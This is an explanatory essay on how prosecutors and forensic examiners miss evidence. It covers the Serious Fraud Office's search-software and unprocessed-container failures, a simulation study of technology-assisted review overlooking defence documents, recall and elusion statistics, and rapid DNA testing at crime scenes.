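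The fault affected the prosecution of three people over alleged bribery in Sierra Leone by London Mining, a company the SFO had been investigating since 2016. Shahid reports that the SFO told the defence about more than 40 unprocessed containers, holding 600,000 items. Houssemayne du Boulay, who also represented one of these defendants, says that the containers had failed to process on Autonomy and that the SFO had then left them untouched for years. The SFO had moved the case to Axcelerate in December 2022, according to a list it released under the Freedom of Information Act (Serious Fraud Office, 2026). The case was on the new system for almost three years before anyone noticed the files were missing.

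Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) overstates the contents by describing them as almost 600,000 missed items of evidence. Houssemayne du Boulay says only that many of the files were new, which implies that the SFO already had copies of some, and the total doesn't show how many were relevant to the case. But until someone had checked the files, no one could rule out that some of them helped the defence.

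After the discovery, the SFO conceded that it could not be ready for trial. On 12 February 2026 it offered no evidence, and The Independent's *Serious Fraud Office reviews 20 cases after issues with evidence software* reports that the court acquitted all three defendants. According to the Law Gazette, the SFO said there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction, citing a combination of trial delays, difficulties obtaining and reviewing material, and challenges with witness evidence. The unopened containers seem to be why the SFO missed its trial date, and may well account for much of the difficulty with reviewing material. They don't obviously explain the trouble with witnesses, although long delays can weaken witnesses' memories. It's unclear whether the prosecution would have succeeded if the SFO had processed every file at the start.

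### The encoding fault in Axcelerate

The replacement system also had a fault, which people sometimes confuse with the other two. In the 2025 statement *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, Wagstaff, the SFO's interim director of legal services, describes an "encoding issue" that affected how some words appeared in documents loaded into Axcelerate, but he gives no examples. In general, an encoding is the system a computer uses to represent letters as numbers. If one program writes a file in one encoding and another program reads it in a different one, "café" can turn into "cafÃ©", and a search for "café" will then miss it.

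If the SFO's fault was of this kind, the document was on the system and the search term was correct, but the stored text was wrong. With Autonomy's punctuation rule, the text was correct but the search term was inadequate, and with the containers, there was no text to search. The SFO says it has corrected the encoding fault and informed the relevant defendants in cases then before the courts. In a freedom-of-information answer, the Serious Fraud Office (2024) said that its own staff had made the repair and that it kept no central count of the defendants informed, and it refused to reveal how many cases the fault had affected. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, allowed the SFO to withhold that number but ordered it to disclose how many Autonomy cases it was reviewing.

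### The review of 66 convictions

The SFO has known since October 2022 that the punctuation problem went beyond one case. It eventually identified 66 past cases in which it had used Autonomy and obtained convictions. Wagstaff's account of the review suggests that staff first checked how each case team had built its searches, starting with cases whose defendants were in prison. They cleared many cases at this stage and planned to repeat searches in some of the others. Checking how the searches were built was a sensible first step because a team that had used wildcards throughout would have avoided the fault.

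In February 2026, Luxton reported that only three of the 66 cases remained and that the SFO had found nothing to cast doubt on the safety of any conviction. She also announced a second review, of about 20 cases that the container fault may have affected. The SFO had already resolved one of those and found no evidence that it had missed anything.

The weight the first result deserves depends on how many searches the SFO reran. In one freedom-of-information answer, the Serious Fraud Office (2025) said it had rerun searches in four cases. In a second answer, the Serious Fraud Office (2025) said the corrected searches had found 23,648 additional items, or about 5,900 per case. All four cases had ended in prison sentences. The SFO reviewed the new items using what it called "tailored approaches" and disclosed none of them to the defence. That phrase does not make clear whether anyone read them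 all.

The four cases show that the fault could hide thousands of items in a single case. Multiplying 5,900 by 66 would be a mistake, though, since the SFO presumably repeated searches where it had most reason for concern. Houssemayne du Boulay argues that the SFO should rerun the searches in the historical cases, and says it has resisted doing so in those he knows about. He is a defence lawyer who has acted against the SFO, but his argument is a good one. The SFO told Shahid that where it had needed to repeat searches, it had corrected the terms. Neither that reply nor Luxton's update gives a new number.

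The statement that nothing casts doubt on a conviction is also narrower than it may sound. Material can meet the test for disclosure before a trial without meeting the stricter test the SFO applies after a conviction, when it looks for material that might make the conviction unsafe. This apparently happened with at least one document. Crosby (2026), in *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material*, reported on 27 March that the SFO had found material it should have given a defendant before trial but did not think it undermined the conviction. The same day, Coyle (2026), in *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software*, mentioned reports that a convicted person might use evidence disclosed in the review in an appeal.

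The SFO itself decides whether new material matters. It says the law doesn't allow it to hand this decision to outsiders, though it took advice from external lawyers in some cases. A defendant who disagrees may be able to go to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, but would be in a weak position to argue about documents they have never seen.

The Serious Fraud Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), published in July, repeats that the first review found nothing to cast doubt on a past conviction. It mentions the separate review of 20 cases but gives no result. As of early October 2026, neither the SFO nor a court appears to have announced an outcome for that review or the possible appeal.

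Seized documents may also go astray during checks for legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The SFO has to keep privileged documents away from the case team until independent lawyers have assessed them. In October 2026, Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials* reported an oversight body's warning that the SFO had no reliable system for tracking them. If a document stays in quarantine by mistake, the case team's searches won't find it.

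### Why nobody noticed

A search that returns nothing looks the same whether the documents don't exist or the search has failed. In practice the fault was probably even harder to notice, because most searches would have returned something. An investigator who typed "forecast" would have received hundreds of documents, nearly all containing the word in the middle of a sentence, and could have checked every one without finding a mistake.

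HMCPSI also observes that users know the search function in Microsoft Word, which finds every occurrence of a word, and assume that a document review system will do the same. It adds that no such system is infallible. Software that converts scanned pages into text, for example, can misread letters and put the wrong words in the index. This is a fair warning about search in general, but it's a weak excuse for the punctuation fault, because full stops at the ends of sentences are much more predictable than scanning errors.

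The usual safeguard in English law failed as well. In *R v R* (2016), the Court of Appeal accepted that prosecutors may rely on search terms in cases this large, but expected them to explain which terms they had used and why, so that the defence could object. The SFO did list its terms in the G4S case. A lawyer checking that list for missing words would have thought a word such as "forecast" was covered. The list was accurate, but the defence couldn't judge it properly without knowing the rule about punctuation.

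The container fault went unnoticed for a different reason. For its 2024 report, HMCPSI examined how the SFO registered and stored seized devices, tested the audit trails, and judged the risk of losing material to be extremely low. The SFO discovered the fault nineteen months later. The inspectors weren't necessarily wrong about the kind of loss they were checking for, because the SFO knew which evidence it had seized and where it was. But it didn't know that part of the contents had never reached the people searching them.

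HMCPSI (2026) planned a follow-up inspection to interview staff about the expansion of PST files, without requesting documents or examining case files. The interviews may show whether staff now understand the risk, but they are unlikely to uncover another unopened container, because staff would have to know about it already.

Houssemayne du Boulay objects to the SFO's reassurance that neither Autonomy fault affects its current system. He compares it to losing papers down the back of a filing cabinet and saying all is well because you have bought new ones. In his view, the real problem was what people failed to do rather than the software, because the punctuation rule did harm only when nobody mentioned it, and the containers did harm only when nobody tried processing them again.

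He is right that new software doesn't remove this kind of risk, and the same is true of software that learns. The SFO told Shahid that it now uses Axcelerate's technology-assisted review. Such a program can rank only the documents loaded into it, so it would miss the contents of an unopened mailbox just as a keyword search does. Its measured recall could still be excellent, because testers would normally sample only the documents on the system.

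### Planted documents and file counts

Both faults would have been easy to find. Somebody could have tested for the first by writing short documents containing "forecast" in the middle of a sentence, before a full stop, before a colon, in brackets and in quotation marks, loading them into a separate test case to keep them out of the evidence, and searching for the word. If they had loaded eight documents and Autonomy had returned five, they would quickly have known there was a fault to explain. Documents with accented letters might have exposed the encoding fault in Axcelerate in the same way.

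This method tests only what its designer thinks of. A tester who puts every planted word in the middle of a sentence will conclude that the search works perfectly. A second test avoids this weakness by using real documents. Staff take a random sample from the case, scan it character by character as Word would, and compare the results with those from the index. HMCPSI says that searching a whole case this way would take months of processing time (years, in another passage), but a sample of 10,000 documents would take much less.

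If 200 documents in the sample contain one of the search terms and the fault hides one in twenty of them, the sample should include about ten hidden documents. The chance that it includes none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. Random sampling is therefore a very good way to find a fault that affects thousands of documents by the same rule, though it's a poor way to find five particular messages on a phone.

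Neither planting a test container nor sampling documents on the system would have reliably revealed the missing files. Autonomy expanded some containers and not others, so a planted one might have opened normally, and a sample can't include documents that never reached the system. The remedy is to reconcile file counts, starting with a separate program that counts the files in each container before processing. Afterwards, every file should either be on the system or appear in a record of what staff or software removed, such as system files or duplicates, and why.

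| Container | Files inside | Removed, with a recorded reason | On the review system | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance mailbox | 48,000 | 6,000 | 42,000 | 0 |
| Laptop backup | 30,000 | 22,500 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Director's old mailbox | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |

It's important to do this for each container separately. The three together hold 93,000 files, of which 49,500 reached the review system. Someone who saw only those totals might attribute the whole difference to duplicates and system files, because processing always removes many of them. The third row is much harder to explain that way. The size of its container is also realistic, since 600,000 items in just over 40 containers averages a little under 15,000 each.

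The counting program may also fail on a damaged or password-protected container. If it does, the container should go on a list of failures for a person to resolve, along with its size, since a mailbox of several gigabytes is unlikely to be empty. In the London Mining case, the list would have had just over 40 entries. Reconciliation would not have revealed the punctuation fault, because every document that Autonomy missed for that reason was on the system and would have been counted.

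Houssemayne du Boulay wants an outside body to check the SFO's methods. Since 2023, organisations that process digital evidence in England and Wales have had to comply with the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice and show this through external accreditation. He says dozens of police forces and other agencies are accredited but the SFO isn't. The SFO told Shahid that it is making progress but can't finish the process until it moves into its new offices, which it expects to do at the end of 2026.

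## Review software that learns from prosecutors: a simulation of hidden defence evidence

The Serious Fraud Office's current system includes technology-assisted review, in which software uses a reviewer's decisions to learn which documents to show next. American civil lawyers used the method first. *An Uncommon Task* dates the earliest research trials with litigators to 2008 and the first use in a civil case to 2012. Prosecutors now use it too, and the US Department of Justice has RelativityOne, a common program of this kind.

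A keyword search misses documents because of rules that can be written down, such as the one about full stops, whereas learning software may miss a document because of what the reviewer clicked on an hour earlier. In 2026 Hartline and colleagues simulated what happens to evidence that helps the defence when the software learns from a prosecutor's choices. They found almost no official guidance on the question. The disclosure chapter in the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors doesn't mention the software, and a 92-page survey of court rulings on technology-assisted review contains the word "criminal" once and "Brady" not at all.

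### How the software chooses the next document

The simulations use a procedure called continuous active learning, which works in rounds:

1. The program picks a first batch of documents, say 50, at random or with a keyword search.
2. A lawyer reads each document and labels it positive (more like this) or negative.
3. The program fits a classifier to the labels. This is a formula that scores documents by how much they resemble the positive ones.
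4. It scores and ranks every document that nobody has read yet.
5. The 50 highest-ranked documents become the next batch. The lawyer labels them, and the program fits the classifier again using all the labels so far.
6. The review stops when several batches in a row contain nothing positive.

The method is good at finding more of what a lawyer has already found. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) tested a version that needed only a short query or one relevant document to start. It did better than its rivals on most topics in four sets of tasks, one of them legal. Part of the reason is that the program always shows the lawyer the documents most likely to be positive. Other kinds of machine learning ask people about borderline cases, which improves the classifier faster but makes them read more irrelevant documents.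 The drawback of showing the likeliest documents is that the program explores little. Once it has an example of one sort of positive document, it keeps showing that sort until there are none left, and then the lawyer stops.

### Four ways to lose a defence document

Hartline and colleagues call the whole collection U, the incriminating documents P, and the documents that help the defence D. The rest of U is irrelevant. They identify four risks to D, which can be illustrated with an invented case where prosecutors suspect three managers of inflating invoices.

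The first risk is that reviewers don't label D as positive. A lawyer finds an email in which the finance director assures a manager that the invoices are correct. She sets it aside for the defence, as she should, but clicks "negative" because it doesn't prove the fraud. The program then moves similar emails down the ranking, including one in which the director repeats the assurance to someone else.

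D may also be rare. If the company's server holds 5,000 incriminating emails and only five helpful ones, the first batch will probably contain several incriminating emails and no helpful ones. The program then has no example of a helpful email to learn from.

Even with plenty of examples, a simple classifier may be unable to capture P and D together. Suppose the program used only the hour at which each email was sent. The managers emailed about their plot after 8 p.m., the finance director sent assurances before 8 a.m., and everyone sent routine emails in between. A cut-off at 8 p.m. catches the plotting and one at 8 a.m. catches the assurances, but no single cut-off separates both from the routine emails.

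Finally, D may be too varied for any simple classifier to detect, even one built only for that purpose. Conspirators' messages tend to share authors, dates and vocabulary, but all three differ between an alibi in a message to a sister, a payment to the main witness and a confession by a stranger.

### What the simulations found

Hartline and colleagues used invented data. They represented each document as a point on a plane, so the program had only two numbers to describe it. They grouped the points into clusters, assuming that similar documents lie close together. In most of the simulations, the classifier was a straight line separating the documents predicted to be positive from those predicted to be negative.

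The simulation used an easy set of 500 incriminating documents, 100 defence documents and 1,000 irrelevant ones, placed so that one straight line could separate the first two groups from the third. When the simulated reviewer labelled only the incriminating documents as positive, the program found those but missed the defence documents. It found both kinds when the reviewer labelled both as positive and nothing else changed, though the defence documents came more slowly because there were fewer of them. The failure doesn't come from a weak program, since the better the software is at finding incriminating documents, the fewer others a prosecutor will come across by accident.

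The test of rarity reduced the defence documents to 10 out of 1,600. A combined search for incriminating and defence documents found none of the ten, even though the reviewer would have labelled them correctly. If the first batch holds 50 random documents, it will contain about 16 incriminating ones on average, and there is a 73% chance that it will contain none of the ten. The program then searches for more documents like the relevant ones it has already found. With separate searches for the two kinds, the program found all ten defence documents soon after random selection had produced the first.

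That last condition matters because, in a random ordering of 1,600 documents, the first of the ten turns up after about 145 on average. On the phone with 100,000 messages, the first of the five alibi messages would turn up after about 16,700. A separate search therefore prevents incriminating documents from skewing the results, but somebody still has to supply an example or a good description of what to look for.

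The remaining simulations changed the shape of the data. In one set, a line could separate either P or D from everything else, but no line could separate both at once. In the other, D fell into three scattered groups. Two methods in the table, multicalibration and support vector machines, can draw more complicated boundaries than a single line.

| Data | How the search ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
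| No single line fits both P and D | One search, one line | All of P well before D, and many irrelevant documents to read |
| Same | One search, multicalibration | Both P and D, but again many irrelevant documents |
| Same | Two searches, one line each | Both P and D, with the smaller set D complete first |
| Same | One search, support vector machine | Both P and D, with D slower and few irrelevant documents |
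| D in three scattered groups | Two searches, one line each | Part of D missing unless the reviewer reads many irrelevant documents |
| Same | One search, multicalibration | Progress on D stalls for a while, which might lead a reviewer to stop |
| Same | One search, support vector machine | Both P and D, with D slower |

The published coordinates show why one line did badly in the first row. The centre of the irrelevant group is about 4.1 units from the centres of both P and D, but only 2.1 units from the straight line joining them. The points in each group spread out by about one unit. A boundary halfway between the irrelevant documents and D alone would misclassify about 2% of each, while the equivalent boundary for P and D together would misclassify about 14%. The reviewer sees the incriminating documents run out while the batches fill with irrelevant ones, and may well stop with most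 of D unread.

A support vector machine solves this problem by adding dimensions. In the invoice example, the program could add a second number for each email, its distance in hours from the middle of the working day. The early and late emails both score high on this number, so a single cut-off now catches them all.

### Multicalibration and its price

Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. In the easy set, 600 of the 1,600 documents are positive, so a program that gave every document a 37.5% chance of being positive would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Multicalibration rules out such a program by requiring predictions to be calibrated within each of many subgroups as well.

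The algorithm begins with all the documents in one group. It looks for a straight line that puts noticeably more of the positive labels on one side, and splits the group along that line. It repeats this within each new group until no line helps. If it ends up with too many groups, it merges those with similar shares of positives. Each group's score is the share of its documents read so far that the reviewer labelled positive, and the next batch comes from the highest-scoring group. The first line may separate the incriminating documents in one corner, and a later line the defence documents in another, which a single line couldn't do.

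Hartline and colleagues report that multicalibration consistently found the defence documents but made the reviewer read more irrelevant ones. One likely reason is that every document in a group gets the same score, so the program can't rank the most promising documents above borderline ones. The paper's text and graph caption disagree about whether P or D came first in the first multicalibration test.

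They also prove that the final groups will be nearly pure if the positive documents form clusters that can each be separated from the irrelevant ones by a line. But the proof covers only the documents used to form the groups, which somebody has already labelled. If the lawyers haven't yet read any defence documents, the algorithm has no basis for separating them from the irrelevant ones. Multicalibration addresses variety among the relevant documents, but it seems unlikely to help much when one kind is rare.

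### How much of this carries over to real cases

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no commercial software, used no real case files and don't estimate how often prosecutors lose evidence in this way. They sensibly chose artificial data because, if a commercial tool had missed an email in a real case, they couldn't have said whether the cause was the labelling, the rarity or some hidden setting. But this meant they decided in advance where the defence documents would lie. The simulations show that the failures are possible and explain how they happen.

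Hartline and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional results are general because any data set is either separable by the classifier or it isn't. This is true, but it doesn't help a prosecutor work out which kind she has. Real programs describe a document with thousands of numbers, perhaps one for each word or phrase, which usually makes groups much easier to separate. Hartline and colleagues concede that if the data are separable, multicalibration and separate searches will bring limited benefit. They are more confident that unlabelled and rare defence evidence will cause trouble in most real uses, and I think the simulations support this, because neither problem depends on the shape of the boundary.

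Two earlier studies look more reassuring. In one, *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015), continuous active learning reached high recall on every facet of a topic as well as on the topic overall. The facets were all parts of what the reviewer was looking for, so the study is good evidence that a reviewer who labels defence documents as positive will find several kinds of them, but it doesn't bear on a reviewer who labels them negative.

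Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, argued that a search can miss documents without missing information. He used software to sort 1,676 prejudiced remarks from social media into 100 topics, then simulated a search that found about 81% of the remarks, including some from every topic. However, topics averaged about 17 remarks, and if misses fall at random, the chance of missing all 17 is far below one in a billion. A remark that is the only one of its kind would have about a 19% chance of being missed, and evidence for the defence may well be a single email that would not count as a topic.

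Language models could make this question out of date, but probably not soon. Hartline and colleagues expect them to supplement continuous active learning, for instance by summarising documents for the reviewer. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (LegalTech News, January 2026) likewise predicted that such models would not largely replace ordinary relevance review in 2026.

### Three changes to the way prosecutors search

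Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run the software twice, once for incriminating evidence and once for defence evidence. They consider the burden small enough to justify doing this before anyone has measured the risk in real cases. In their simulations the second search needed little extra reading, but the simulated reviewer recognised every defence document on sight. A real prosecutor may not know what the defence will be. The defence could supply a short description to start the search, which would also make up for the missing first example. However, some defendants will have good reasons not to reveal their case so early.

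The second recommendation is to label defence material as positive whenever a reviewer finds it. This takes one click, and the comparison on the easy data set suggests that it makes an enormous difference. But the reviewer has to recognise the material. Hartline and colleagues cite Jennifer Mason McAward's study of 386 *Brady* rulings, which classed 42% of the violations as unintentional. A prosecutor who doesn't see why an email matters will click "negative" in good faith, and the program will then hide similar emails.

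Their third recommendation is that prosecutors' offices buy software with flexible classifiers. This may change less than expected, because some commercial tools already have them. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2024) compared the recall, precision, effort and cost of their own program and a leading provider's support vector machine on the same documents from a large Irish lawsuit. The study also shows that researchers can test commercial software on real files. A similar study of criminal cases would have to measure recall for defence documents separately.

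Hartline and colleagues also suggest that prosecutors tell the defence how they used the software, including whether they ran it twice and how they labelled defence material. This seems at least as useful as the other proposals, because a defence lawyer who learns that prosecutors ran only one search, for incriminating evidence, can ask for a second search for exculpatory evidence.

### When to stop

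Stopping after several empty batches is a rule of thumb that doesn't estimate how many relevant documents remain. Many reviewers therefore aim for a target recall, such as finding 80% of the relevant documents. To estimate recall, they label a random sample of the collection before the review begins, then track the share of the sample's relevant documents that the program has reached. A common rule is to stop the first time this share meets the target.

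Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this rule stops too early on average. In a simplified version of their example, every document in a huge collection is relevant, the target is 50% and the random sample contains ten documents, so the reviewer stops on reaching the fifth sampled document. Ten random points divide the collection into eleven stretches of equal average length, so the fifth lies on average 5/11 of the way through, and the expected recall is about 45%. Recall falls short because the reviewer checks the estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it reaches the target, which often happens when the estimate is too high by chance.

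Lewis and colleagues offer a rule that allows for this by making the reviewer continue longer. With 14 relevant documents in the sample, for example, a reviewer who wants to be 95% confident of 80% recall has to go on until the program has reached all 14. If recall were still below 80%, the chance of having reached them all would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. They also found that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of review, because reviewers don't have to read as far beyond the target.

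Even a valid guarantee can be worthless to the defence if it covers P and D together. In the easy data set, a prosecutor could truthfully report a recall of 83% for a search that found all 500 incriminating documents and none of the 100 defence documents. On the phone, a prosecutor could likewise report 95% for a search that found all 100 incriminating messages and none of the five alibi messages.

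Recent research on stopping rules doesn't remove this difficulty. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) introduces one program that works for many recall targets and lets users choose between finding more and reading less. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises existing rules because they count relevant documents without considering what each one contains. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence to make the decision that depends on it. That is reasonable for a review of medical trials but would be risky in a prosecution, because the evidence may seem sufficient to charge somebody long before anyone has read the message that clears him.

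### Sampling what the software left behind

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the documents that the software didn't select and calculate the share that is relevant, which lawyers call elusion. Relativity's help page *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes a version of this test built into RelativityOne, which samples the "discard pile". Civil courts sometimes order such a test. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports an order for a sample of about 2,400 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The law firm Sidley quotes a court-appointed expert who put the typical sample size at 1,000 to 2,400.

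The detector flagged 1,089 of the messages on the phone and left 98,911 unflagged. Suppose an officer reads 300 of the unflagged messages at random and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of all the unflagged messages were relevant, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are relevant, but 1% of 98,911 is roughly 990 messages. The detector found 90 incriminating messages, so if it had missed another 990, its recall would be about 8%.

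A sample of 2,400 with no hits is better, but the review could still have missed about 120 relevant messages, which would mean a recall of only 42%. The margin of two percentage points, which a civil court may find acceptable, corresponds to almost 2,000 messages on this phone. When relevant documents are rare, elusion can be low even if recall is poor.

The alibi messages are even harder to find. If the software flagged none of the five, a sample of 300 unflagged messages has about a 1.5% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 2,400 has about a 12% chance. If the officer reads a share *f* of the unflagged messages, her chance of missing all five is (1 − *f*)⁵, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.45. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would therefore have to read about 44,600 messages, which would take 124 hours at ten seconds each, and she would also have to recognise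 a question about milk as evidence of an alibi.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post on the blog of ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the unread documents can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already read and classified. A relevant document that someone read and wrongly rejected is also a miss, like the lobby footage in Derrick Ulett's case. For this check to help a defendant, the second reader would need to ask whether each document helps the defence, not just whether the first reader applied the prosecution's definition correctly.

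In civil cases, lawyers sometimes let the other side inspect a sample of the rejected documents. Hartline and colleagues point out that this may be impossible in a criminal case. Federal prosecutors can generally withhold a witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified, so they may refuse to show the defence a random sample of those statements before trial.

### Does *Brady* cover evidence that nobody has read?

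According to Kim, courts had not resolved by August 2026 whether *Brady* covers messages that police hold but nobody has opened. Hartline and colleagues argue that it should cover them, because courts have gradually widened the duty to search and already treat accidental non-disclosure as suppression. Most lower courts that have considered the matter allow prosecutors to comply by giving the defence everything, even if no prosecutor knows what is in it. From this, Hartline and colleagues infer that a prosecutor who holds back some of the files must be taking a risk. The inference is plausible but not compelling, and they acknowledge that a court could read the same rulings to mean that prosecutors needn't search every file.

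Other rulings support the opposite conclusion. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence don't violate due process unless they act in bad faith. A court could treat an unread message as only potentially useful. Kim also cites *United States v. Hsia* (1998), in which a judge refused to let prosecutors hand over 600,000 documents and leave the defendant to find the helpful ones. But prosecutors had to point out only evidence that the government knew was favourable, so those who read fewer documents would have fewer to identify.

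In 1992, a federal appeals court suggested a compromise in which a more burdensome search would require a better prospect of finding something. If courts revived this approach for unread evidence, review software could expand the prosecution's duty by making searches less burdensome.

Hartline and colleagues prefer strict liability, under which a failure to disclose would count as suppression even if nobody knew the evidence existed. They reason that prosecutors are in the best position to prevent the error, and that a rule about results will outlast any rule about particular software. Strict liability would give prosecutors a reason to run the second search. Its main weakness is that it works only if somebody finds the missing evidence, which is unlikely when the government has the only copy. The defendant would still have to show that the evidence might have changed the verdict. Prosecutors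 might also respond by handing over everything, which would leave the search to defence lawyers who may have worse software or none.

### May prosecutors search files outside the warrant?

In 2003, US Army investigators copied an accounting firm's hard drives under a warrant that concerned one of its clients. The drives also held many other clients' files. By the end of 2004, the investigators had separated the files covered by the warrant from the rest. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, barred them from searching the remaining files without a new warrant. But if those files contained something that would help a defendant, *Brady* might require prosecutors to find it.

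Courts could settle the conflict by deciding that *Brady* doesn't apply to files outside the warrant, or that it applies to everything the government has copied. Hartline and colleagues also describe a middle position, which they call the encounter rule. Investigators would have to disclose any file helpful to the defence that they came across while sorting the drives, but couldn't run a separate search for more.

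Under that rule, the software's settings would largely determine which files investigators came across. If they labelled files that help the defence as negative, the program would steer them away from similar ones, as it did in the first simulation. Hartline and colleagues therefore want courts to let investigators label such files as positive, and they suggest multicalibration where a second search is forbidden.

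This request is modest, since the investigators are already allowed to look through the drives to sort them. But a positive label makes the program look for more files of the same kind, including files outside the warrant. A judge who had forbidden a separate search might reasonably object that this was much the same search. It could also affect the privacy of the accountant's other clients, who had nothing to do with the case.

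## Biological and other physical traces: rapid tests and automated microscopes

A laboratory, like review software, can miss evidence by looking for only one kind. The Open University's *CSI*, an article by two psychologists, describes a rape and murder case in which detectives told a forensic laboratory to look only for semen, and the examiners missed blood that turned out to be integral to the case. The article takes the story from other researchers and doesn't name the case, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how often it happens.

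Those researchers concluded that examiners may do more harm by knowing too little about a case than by knowing too much. This complicates the usual remedy for contextual bias, which is to withhold case information, because an examiner who hasn't heard that the victim fought back may not think to look for the attacker's blood.

Before a physical trace can become evidence, somebody has to notice it at the scene, judge it relevant, sample it, test it and interpret the result. Automation is used mainly in testing, but a fast result can also affect what investigators look for next. Mistakes are harder to undo than in a search of messages, because an unread message stays on the phone but an unsampled bloodstain usually disappears when somebody cleans the room.

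### What people miss without a machine

Forensic handbooks recommend searching a scene in a systematic pattern, such as a grid, to avoid missing anything. Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot (2026), in *Decision-making at the crime scene*, reviewed 32 studies of how investigators work and doubt that a pattern can guarantee that nothing is missed. They cite an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. Twenty did not notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, although most had looked straight at it.

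Crime scene investigators have similar trouble. In another study in the review, 37 of them examined a mock scene while researchers tracked their eye movements. Fifteen looked closely at a blood pattern caused by a gunshot, eleven commented on its significance, and seven used it to find the bullet. Most of the others never looked closely at the pattern, but eight did and still didn't use it to find the bullet.

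The more experienced investigators in that study reconstructed events more accurately, but experience can also narrow a search. Claire van den Eeden and colleagues compared investigators with forensic science students near the end of their degrees. Participants had 30 minutes to explore panoramic images of a house where the researchers had staged a murder disguised as a suicide, with a mannequin hanging in a stairwell. Luther reports in *The Effects of Bias on Crime Scene Investigators* that the students secured more of the traces connected with the crime. According to Udo and colleagues, the researchers' explanation was that investigators concentrated on objects likely to be useful as evidence, while students considered a wider range.

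For a similar experiment, described in *The added value of behavioural information in crime scene investigations*, de Roo, de Gruijter and colleagues (2022) built a virtual house in which a murder could be mistaken for suicide. Fourteen investigative psychologists noticed more signs of unusual behaviour than 40 crime scene examiners did. One such sign was a messy bathroom in an otherwise tidy home, which might lead an examiner to the towels on the floor. Examiners who received a psychological report pointing out these signs collected more of the relevant traces. But according to Udo and colleagues, the examiners who had wrongly settled on suicide were very confident, and none changed their minds.

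### How a rapid DNA test works and what it uses up

A DNA profile records the lengths of certain repeated stretches of DNA, which vary between people. To produce one, a laboratory extracts the DNA from a sample, measures how much there is, copies the relevant stretches many times and sorts the copies by length. A rapid DNA device automates this work inside a cartridge, using chemistry rather than machine learning. After someone inserts a swab, the device can return a profile within 90 minutes, according to *Objective data on DNA success rates can aid the selection process*.

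Some devices save time by copying the DNA without purifying it first, so residues such as those on a cigarette end can interfere. Rapid devices are also less sensitive than laboratory equipment, and they use up any sample put into them, whereas a laboratory can store part of the extracted DNA for a later test. In *Decision support for using mobile rapid DNA analysis at the crime scene*, Mapes, Stoel and colleagues (2019) estimate the chance of getting a profile from a balaclava at 90% in the laboratory and 85% on the device. By these figures, the device fails 15% of the time, and the laboratory would have succeeded in a third of those cases. An investigator who gets no profile from the device can't tell whether the laboratory would have produced one.

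Suppose a burglar cuts himself on a window, and the police suspect a neighbour whose fingermark is on the frame. An investigator puts the only swab of blood into a rapid DNA device, which uses up the sample and produces no profile. A laboratory might have found another man's profile, which would have supported the neighbour's claim that he touched the window on an innocent visit. The only record of the blood is now a failed test, and the defence has no sample left to examine.

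This defendant would have little recourse under American law, because under *Arizona v. Youngblood* he would have to prove bad faith. In that case, the police had failed to refrigerate clothing with semen on it. In 2000, twelve years after the Supreme Court ruled against Larry Youngblood, a newer DNA test on the surviving evidence cleared him, which would have been impossible if an earlier test had used it all up.

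### The same swabs in the device and the laboratory

In 2020 and 2021, Dutch researchers tried a rapid DNA device on 135 samples from 47 real cases. The device travelled in a police vehicle, and experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) interpreted its results. For most traces, investigators used a swab that splits in two, so that one half could go into the device and the other to NFI's laboratory. *Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples* (de Roo, Mapes and colleagues, 2023) found that the device was suited mainly to visible blood from a single person. The table counts profiles good enough for the Dutch DNA database.

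| Trace | Samples | Good profiles from the device | Good profiles from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 97 | 41 (42%) | 91 (94%) |
| Saliva | 25 | 2 (8%) | 13 (52%) |

At least 50 blood samples therefore gave a good profile in the laboratory but not on the device, though some of the device's poorer profiles could still support a more limited comparison. The device helped identify somebody in 25 cases. In about nine cases, the laboratory made an identification that the device had missed. If investigators had put whole swabs into the device, they might have lost those identifications permanently.

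Some errors were less obvious than a failed test. In four samples, the device showed one person's DNA while the laboratory found a mixture from two or more people. Nobody has a reason to retest a stain that appears to contain only the victim's blood, but the fainter second profile the device missed may belong to the attacker. If that profile isn't the defendant's, it could be his most important evidence.

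On another occasion, a nearly complete DNA profile of an unknown man appeared in a cartridge lane that the technicians had left empty. The researchers compared it with the DNA database and with profiles of the manufacturer's employees, among others, but never identified him. They could tell it was contamination because the lane was supposed to be empty. If it had appeared in a lane with a real sample, the police might have spent months looking for him.

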